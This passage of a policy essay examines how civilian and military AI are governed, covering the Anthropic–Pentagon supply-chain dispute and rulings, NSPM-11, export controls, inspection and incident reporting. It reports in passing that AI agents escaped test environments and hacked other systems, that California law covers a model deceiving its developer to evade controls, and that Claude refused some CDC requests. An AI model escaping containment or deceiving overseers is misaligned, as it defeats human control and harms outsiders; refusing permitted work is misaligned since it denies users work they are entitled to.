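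Cheverton describes what such rules could do but does not measure what they have done, and the study's sponsor, PrimerAI, sells AI software to defence and intelligence agencies. Still, both mechanisms are plausible, and a large customer can only partly escape them by paying for its own version. Cheverton, who spent 15 years at Britain's defence ministry, also wants military technical standards to match civilian ones as far as possible, because this makes it cheaper for armies to buy ordinary products. This cost argument is close to the case for a common core.

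### How the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a separate version, Claude Gov, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

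Like most AI companies, Anthropic has a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with its models. Its policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what military staff asked Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

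In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its three million staff. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

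Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The California court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger and the other that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, but conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

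The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. The Department of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury suspended Claude, so civil servants whose work had nothing to do with weapons lost access to the model because of a disagreement about two military uses.

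In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Such laws let officials exclude a supplier if someone might sabotage or manipulate its product to interfere with government systems. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

### Two courts, two answers

The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

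The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and nobody disputed that the company had no access to a model once the military was running it. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic because of the company's hostility in the press. The court didn't believe that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

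On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. In the majority's view, this left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

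The rulings can both stand, because they concern different laws and partly different actions.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm, under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No, it doesn't meet the law's definition | Yes, the Pentagon had good grounds to think so |
| Was this punishment for speech? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, the reason was its refusal of a contract term |
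| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the government owed it one before acting | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The evidence in the California case came from both civilian and military uses of Claude. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and the court found no evidence of what the executive's concern was.

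Anthropic and the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the unpredictability of AI. Amodei argued that the military shouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons because it was too unreliable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability helped to justify distrust of the supplier. By that reasoning the Pentagon could exclude any AI company, since every large model is hard to predict.

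On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing doesn't guarantee a different result.

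### The contract-termination clause

While the lawsuits continued, the White House made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report the exception to the White House within 30 days.

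It is unclear whether a usage policy breaks this rule. A company that can't see or switch off its model arguably can't "prevent use" of it, and the California court found that Anthropic could do neither. On a broader reading, a contractual ban prevents use even if nobody can enforce it technically, because military lawyers will advise staff to obey it. The government's treatment of Anthropic suggests it would prefer the broader reading.

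Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in separate essays in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do, which could be the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company.

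### A usage policy as a single framework

Anthropic's usage policies worked much like a common core with rules added for each field. Two bans applied to all customers, including the Pentagon, while ordinary customers faced more restrictions and military users got extra permissions. No legislature had passed a comparable set of rules for civilian and military uses. Like many voluntary frameworks, the policies were also weak because nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether it followed them.

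The government objected more to who was making the rules than to their content. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at the February meeting, and NSPM-11 bars national security agencies from unlawful surveillance. But the Pentagon wouldn't let a supplier decide which lawful uses were acceptable, and it had other suppliers.

A single company has limited power to restrict military uses of AI. Anthropic's two bans bound the Pentagon only while it used Claude. Once it could use OpenAI's and xAI's models in Maven, its targeting system, the bans had no effect on how the military fights. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two bans, the Pentagon would have found them much harder to avoid. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

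### Who should decide what is lawful

The best argument for the government is democratic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, the limits on an army would depend on which company won the contract and would change whenever that company revised its policy. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, adds a practical concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier with control over lawful uses of a vital tool creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, described such a case in a court declaration. He said Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the military could telephone the company in real time to request an exception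 to one of its bans. A commander would not want to wait for that call during a missile attack.

This argument is strong against a company that could interrupt an operation, but weaker against one that states its limits before anyone signs a contract. Armies routinely accept limits from manufacturers. For example, an aircraft maker specifies how much weight a wing can bear, and a general who dislikes the limit can buy a different aircraft or exceed the limit and take responsibility.

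Anthropic's best argument is that it knows where its product fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and weren't meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. When used for surveillance, it might also collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The break-ins that Anthropic later found in its cybersecurity tests make the warning about weapons more credible. But the company had missed that behaviour before release, so a maker doesn't always know its product best. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model themselves before the military uses it.

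Besides reliability, Anthropic also held that dropping the limits would contradict its values and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. An objection about reliability should no longer apply once a model passes a demanding enough test, which the Pentagon could help design. Objecting to surveillance even when it works perfectly is a political view. A company may hold that view and decline the work because of it, but it has no special authority to settle the question for everyone else.

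Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, proposes a compromise for businesses. The maker should have a strong say over whether a very capable model is safe to release, while the organisation that uses it should decide on each action, because that organisation bears the consequences. This reasoning suits a bank that approves its own payments, but it fits war badly because the heaviest consequences of a wrong strike fall on people like the families in Minab, who are neither the maker nor the user. Their interests are a reason for limits set by law.

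Both sides agreed on more than the lawsuits suggest. The California court noted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. A sensible rule would let the maker state its limits, let the government refuse them, and let either side end the deal without punishment. This would protect the company, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an autonomous weapon that used another supplier's AI.

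### Export controls as a test of a blurred boundary

Defenders of separate regimes can reply that a blurred boundary can still be useful. Governments have long controlled exports of dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, night-vision equipment and some chemicals, although nobody can neatly sort these into civilian and military products.

Export controls separate civilian from military goods by combining three tests. Officials keep a list of goods with technical thresholds, look at who is buying and for what purpose, and use a catch-all clause for goods that aren't on the list. Under EU law, for example, an exporter may need a licence for an ordinary product if it learns that the buyer wants it for chemical weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. As an example of a threshold, many countries exempt many thermal cameras that record no more than nine frames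 a second, so manufacturers sell slowed-down versions abroad. A slow camera can still help a soldier see at night, but it is much less useful for tracking a fast target. The threshold is arbitrary and people smuggle goods that exceed it, but it makes good equipment slower and more expensive for an enemy to obtain.

AI fits this model only in part. A company that hosts its own closed model has an account for each customer and can usually tell a defence ministry from a shop, so checking buyers at the point of sale could work. Afterwards the company might learn very little about how the model is used, as Anthropic did once Claude Gov was running on other companies' platforms. For open-weight models there is no sale to check. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when it classed strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released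 a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years without bringing charges, and by 2000 the government had largely relaxed the controls. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted models that developers had already published, and the next administration dropped it that May.

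Thresholds are also harder to set for AI models than for hardware. An inspector can measure a camera's frames per second, but no single number separates a model that can choose targets from one that can sort parcels, because the same model may do both. The computing used in training is easy to count, but it measures a model's general ability rather than its military usefulness.

Export controls therefore partly support the reply. They show that a leaky boundary can be worth having if its purpose is to delay an opponent and if officials look at the buyer and the use. But they don't show that a state will accept such a boundary for itself, because governments use them to decide what foreign armies may have, whereas Anthropic tried to limit what its own government could do.

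### Which rules survive the leaks

Rules based on how people use AI work best when the technology moves between civilian and military uses. Directive 3000.09 covers an autonomous weapon whether its software came from a defence contractor or a company that makes shop chatbots. The law of armed conflict and the EU AI Act's military exclusion also depend on use. Supporters of separate rules for war and supporters of sector-by-sector regulation can both keep their positions if they base their rules on use.

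Rules work less well when they assume that civilian and military AI are separate technologies. Viveros Álvarez warned that a model released for civilian use may later be put to military use. If a company bans certain military uses, its customer can avoid the ban by changing supplier. A fault introduced in training is also hard to correct under a separate military regime, because the model's maker may never learn what went wrong on a classified network.

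The leaks therefore strengthen the case for making developers test their models and warn every customer about known faults, because that duty would apply wherever the model ended up. It would also avoid the dispute that caused Anthropic's policy to fail, since the Pentagon could read a warning, use the model anyway, and answer for that decision. The leaks support Viveros Álvarez's proposal for a single framework to the extent that it means a shared duty on developers, not identical rules for users.

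Courts and legislators could settle some of the remaining questions. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, a company that sells to both civilian and military customers will risk losing more than the contract if it insists on its own limits. Usage policies would then probably apply only to civilian customers. If the court reverses the ruling, a company could keep one policy for all customers and risk losing only the sale.

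Congress could make the argument over "any lawful use" mostly irrelevant by changing what is lawful. A statute against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, which is why Nguyen wants Congress to write limits on surveillance into law. The Arms Control Association finds the Senate committee's draft defence bill less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

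Whether civilian and military AI can be kept apart depends partly on how much military systems still share with their civilian versions. Each defence ministry could publish the percentage of its AI systems that run on commercial or open-weight models, without naming them. Testers could then check the military version of a commercial model for faults that customers had reported. If most of the faults appeared in both, regulators in a separate military regime would keep rediscovering problems that civilians already knew about. If few did, because companies had trained the military versions differently, defence ministries would have a good case for testing and regulating their own models.

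## Who could check compliance in both civilian and military settings

Nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether it followed Anthropic's two bans, and a shared law could have the same weakness. A rule that covers a shop, a hospital and a military headquarters needs someone who can inspect all three. European regulators now have strong powers over the companies that make models, but armed forces still mostly check themselves.

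### Testing, stopping and suing

| | General-purpose model sold in the EU | Hospital ranking tool in the EU, from December 2027 | US military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | Its maker, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses to | Its maker, plus an outside assessor for some medical devices | The armed service that buys it, plus the Pentagon's operational test office for major programmes |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office | National regulators, on request | The defence secretary and Congress |
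| Who can stop it | The AI Office | National regulators | Commanders and the defence secretary |
| Who is liable | The maker, through fines | The maker and the hospital | Almost nobody in a civilian court |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Few AI bodies elsewhere have comparable powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 countries that host no leading AI developer. They found that four of the 31 bodies governments had set up specifically for AI had enforcement powers: the AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan office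 that so far exists only in a bill. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The AI Office's powers may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the office could inspect a finished model but not the most dangerous stage of its development.

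Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test leading models, but only with the companies' permission. Schwab and colleagues cite evaluators' complaints that access is inconsistent and lasts days instead of weeks. Access has since improved at two companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, whom it can ask to delay publication. None of this helps much with military use, because an evaluator inside Anthropic can't see more of Claude's work on classified networks than Anthropic can.

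The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to the AI Office is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Its director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary, which gives the office some independence, but it can't block a purchase. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, and the latest budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds. The office was also designed for programmes that take years, so the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models leaves it little time even to plan a test.

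Victims of military mistakes have very little chance in court. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims over combat activities in wartime. The US government paid the families $61.8 million in 1996 without accepting legal liability. European patients, by contrast, will be able to use new EU product liability rules that expressly cover software from December 9, 2026. A patient injured by a defective ranking tool sold after that date could claim against its maker without proving negligence.

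### Three systems for reporting incidents

Inspectors can't observe everything, so they rely on organisations to report what goes wrong. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, already include reporting requirements. The Senate's draft defence bill would add a reporting system for the military.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Senate draft defence bill |
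|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of high-risk systems, and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful models | The Pentagon |
| What they report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury | System failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
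| Who receives it | National authorities or the AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | A Pentagon repository |
| Near misses | No binding duty | Only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls | Included |

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. The EU gives makers of high-risk systems 15 days in most cases, ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Makers of general-purpose models must report "without undue delay". In California the limit is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The act uses California's definition, but an earlier version covered only disasters that killed or seriously injured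 at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars in damage.

Suppose the same model relies on an outdated record in a shop, a hospital and a military headquarters, and people die in each case.

- Shop: a chatbot isn't a high-risk system, so the shop's supplier has no duty to report the death under the EU Act. The maker of the underlying model might, if the model has systemic risk and the maker hears about the death.
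- Hospital: the ranking tool's maker must report to a national authority once the high-risk duties apply.
- Headquarters: the EU Act excludes military use, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Only the Senate's repository would be likely to record the strike.

Three reports about one fault could therefore go to three places, and nobody would be responsible for comparing them. Even within the EU, reports go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that none of them has a mandate to combine or publish the results. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that mandate in any of the 20 jurisdictions they studied. Ten of the 20 had no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI, although EU law covers France and Germany. Only three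 provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a penalty, and two were the EU's.

The Senate's repository would be broader than the civilian laws in that it would include near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) criticises the EU and Californian rules for mostly waiting until someone has been hurt. It proposes earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. These criteria apply to an officer who finds a school on a target list at least as well as they apply to an engineer who finds a dangerous model.

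### Whether one format could serve all three

The three systems could probably share an incident report form, but a shared rule for when to file one doesn't seem feasible. California's law is meant for rare disasters, the EU's for a wide range of harm to individuals, and the Senate's repository for anything that goes wrong with military AI. A California official would learn little from a report on every misranked patient. But all three systems could collect the same basic facts: which model and version was in use, what kind of error it made, how serious the result was or could have been, and whether anyone had fixed it.

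An incident report could list the model version, the error and the type of setting on an unclassified cover sheet, and put the circumstances on a separate page that stayed with the authority in each field. A health regulator would keep the patient's details, and the Pentagon would keep the location of the strike. The model's maker could learn from the cover sheets alone that, for example, version 5 had relied on old records in both a hospital and a military headquarters. The cover sheet would have to leave out the date and the unit, or an enemy might match it to a particular attack.

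The form would still depend on people noticing that AI was involved, and its involvement in the Minab case is still disputed. Existing reporting channels also have gaps. In Korea, serious AI incidents reach the authorities only through voluntary guidelines for financial companies. A report to a privacy regulator depends on someone having lost personal data, so a wrong answer that led to a death might not count.

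People also need a reason to report their own mistakes. India's AI guidelines propose a national database to which people could report without being penalized. NASA has run a similar confidential system for US civil aviation since 1976. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors to it can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Nurses and targeting officers would probably need the same protection before admitting that they had nearly approved a bad AI recommendation.

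### International bodies divide by subject

Viveros Álvarez's proposed global authority would have to be built almost from nothing, because existing forums deal with either civilian or military AI.

| Forum | Scope | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Non-military AI | Assess evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Non-military AI | Bring governments together |
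| Council of Europe convention on AI | AI that affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, except in national defence | Bind the states that ratify it, which supervise themselves |
| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI | All military uses, from logistics to command | Ask states for their views |
| Geneva weapons talks | Autonomous weapons | Draft a text by consensus |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Military AI | Publish declarations that states may endorse |

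The UN's two military tracks differ greatly in scope. General Assembly Resolution 79/239 covers decision support, intelligence, training and cyber operations as well as weapons, as Afina and Mannsperger explain in *Benchmark I*. The Geneva experts' working description, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers only weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. It would not cover a targeting aid whose recommendations a person approves.

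An AI inspectorate would leave a different gap. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun shoots at incoming missiles largely by itself, but Afina and Mannsperger note that it runs on an optimisation algorithm instead of AI. An AI inspector might therefore have no authority over it, though an inspector of autonomous weapons might have some.

### What Geneva and A Coruña produced

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified the treaty and that any of them can block a decision.

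From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked on elements of a possible agreement. Its mandate, restated in CCW (2025), was to do this without prejudging what kind of agreement it would be. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report then went to the CCW's review conference in November, which could have opened negotiations on a treaty.

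Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the proposal over the last two days. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the account isn't neutral, but it is the most detailed. The proposal became a plan for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. A later draft dropped any promise that the instrument would be binding but still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by about 3:30 a.m. on November 21.

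The conference agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It left whether the instrument would be legally binding to a future recommendation by the expert group, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. On compliance checks, the less hopeful view seems more accurate, because the CCW has no inspectors and states haven't yet agreed on rules for them to enforce.

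Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need Russia's consent, but they couldn't make Russia or the United States join. Neither country joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaty.

The REAIM summits have produced further declarations, none of them binding. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4–5, 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles. The endorsing countries affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI weapons, called for risk assessments and robust testing, and agreed to share information about national oversight where national security allowed, which lets each country decide how much the others may learn. The United States and China did not endorse the declaration. About 60 countries, including the United States, had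 endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024, so support fell as the commitments became more specific.

### What officials wanted when they had to choose

Before the summit, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, tested which checks officials would actually ask for. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, describes an exercise that it ran at five regional meetings in 2025. Participants, mostly state officials joined by some outside experts, played a government in an escalating conflict with two months to buy three AI systems:

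- electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an enemy's radio, radar and infrared signals
- a swarm of uncrewed surveillance craft to track smuggling by the enemy
- decision-support software to help commanders, including on the use of force.

Each person voted for three of ten possible safeguards per system. Afina converted the votes into percentages within each region because attendance varied. The table gives rounded results for the decision-support software, the closest of the three systems to a targeting aid.

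| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17% | 18% | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| Access to training data and test records | 17% | 15% | 3% | 15% | 13% |
| Supplier must keep the system reliable | 21% | 19% | 16% | 7% | 7% |
| Supplier must disclose new vulnerabilities | 6% | 20% | 3% | 15% | 13% |
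| Tools to investigate what happened afterwards | 7% | 11% | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| Full control of maintenance | 15% | 4% | 3% | 0% | 15% |
| Independent outside review | 2% | 1% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

The share for legal reviews was almost the same in every region for this software, but for electronic warfare it ranged from 3% in West Asia and the Middle East to 23% in Europe and North America. For the swarm, participants cared most about reliability and regular performance reviews. They evidently wanted different safeguards for different military systems, which is some evidence against a single detailed rulebook even within defence.

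Outside review matters most for a shared authority, but it received little support. For the swarm, it got no votes in three regions. Participants told Afina's team that outside reviewers could supply expertise and public legitimacy, but they worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the reviewers, or giving the job to another government body or to parliament. Some participants in West Asia and the Middle East linked their lack of interest to government agencies doing much of the region's military research themselves.

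These numbers are weak evidence of what regions want. Judging by the percentages, only about ten people voted in the European and North American group and nine in the Latin American one, so the 16% for outside review is five votes. Afina also cautions that a low score meant a lower priority under time pressure, not that a safeguard was unimportant. Civilian buyers might also have passed over outside review if they had two months and three choices.

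In the second half of the exercise, which the European and North American group skipped for lack of time, participants considered what to do after a system caused unintended harm. They wanted to suspend the system at once, send investigators to retrace the decision, check the supplier's contract for liability, and inform the public and neighbouring states. A hospital would take much the same steps after a death, but would not inform neighbouring states.

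### Secret rules and secret results

Outsiders often can't read the rules for military AI, so they can't check whether anyone follows them. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their study because exemptions for it recur in national AI laws and governments often regulate it through unpublished documents. A researcher who finds no rule can't tell whether it is secret or doesn't exist. The study didn't count the exemptions, so it doesn't show how common they are. Korea's AI law, for example, doesn't apply to AI used solely for national defence or security "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", so the government that uses the AI also decides which uses are exempt.

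Defence ministries have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing failure rates can be dangerous, and an inspector could leak secrets or be a spy. But people working in nuclear and aviation safety have had the same problem for decades, and they have found some ways round it.

Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases to count warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design, but inspections still depended on both governments continuing to allow them. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

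The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian material to make them. They don't check how safely nuclear-armed states handle their weapons. Since the late 1980s, a separate civilian board has overseen safety at the sites that make and dismantle nuclear weapons in the United States. Its staff can see classified information, and it publishes much of its work. It can only make recommendations, but the energy secretary must respond to them.

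Aviation offers two other arrangements. The US Air Force generally investigates a serious crash twice. One inquiry is confidential, so that witnesses speak freely and the service can prevent another crash. The other produces a public report. Britain went further after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. A review found that the official analysis of the aircraft's safety had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who did it assumed the aircraft was safe. The defence ministry then set up a Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the ministry but separate from the people who fly and buy aircraft.

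AI is harder to inspect than a warhead because its owner can replace it overnight. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the model's file during testing and later check that the same file was running. Schwab and colleagues mention research on hardware and cryptographic methods that would verify facts about a model without revealing its contents. None of these methods would reveal an outdated target list, so inspectors would also have to check how staff update their data.

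Secrecy is a good argument against publishing detailed results, and probably a decisive one against foreign inspectors for now. Afina and Mannsperger report that China sees trust as the central problem of AI governance and export controls as an attempt to contain China. A government with this view is unlikely to let a foreign team examine its targeting software. Secrecy is a much weaker argument against domestic inspectors who have security clearances and don't answer to the commanders they inspect.

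The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, comes close to being a single inspector for civilian and military settings. It can examine a veterans' hospital or a military headquarters. It has staff with security clearances, and it often publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports. In 2021 it issued an AI accountability framework for federal agencies. It can't order anyone to switch a system off, but its audits could show whether one team of inspectors can do useful work in both settings.

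### What would settle it

A trial could largely show whether one team can inspect both civilian and military AI. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to examine the same commercial model in a veterans' hospital and a military headquarters, with the same errors, such as out-of-date records, planted in each. Specialist health and defence inspectors would then examine the two systems separately. If the single team found nearly as many faults as the specialists, a shared inspectorate would be worth having. If it missed most of the military ones, each field would need its own inspectors, and a shared authority could at most combine their reports. The trial would also have to record whether either organisation fixed the faults, because inspections achieve little if nobody acts on them.

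Regulators could test a common incident form at lower cost by using it on old cases, such as Waymo's school-bus violations, the Patriot shootings and the strike in Minab. Two groups of readers would independently fill in the form for each case. If they disagreed about the type of error or the role of AI, the form would need clearer definitions before any law required it.

UNIDIR could also repeat its exercise with hospital managers and benefits officials, who would choose among the same ten safeguards. If they too put outside review near the bottom, the military participants' reluctance might have more to do with deadlines than with secrecy.

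Some evidence will come from decisions governments must make anyway. The final US defence bill will show whether the repository survives, and Congress's budget will determine whether the test office has enough staff to check autonomous weapons. If the Commission opens its investigations, they should clarify whether the EU's strongest regulator has authority over AI tests that harm outsiders. The Geneva talks have until 2028 to produce a text, but a text without binding rules would give inspectors nothing to enforce.
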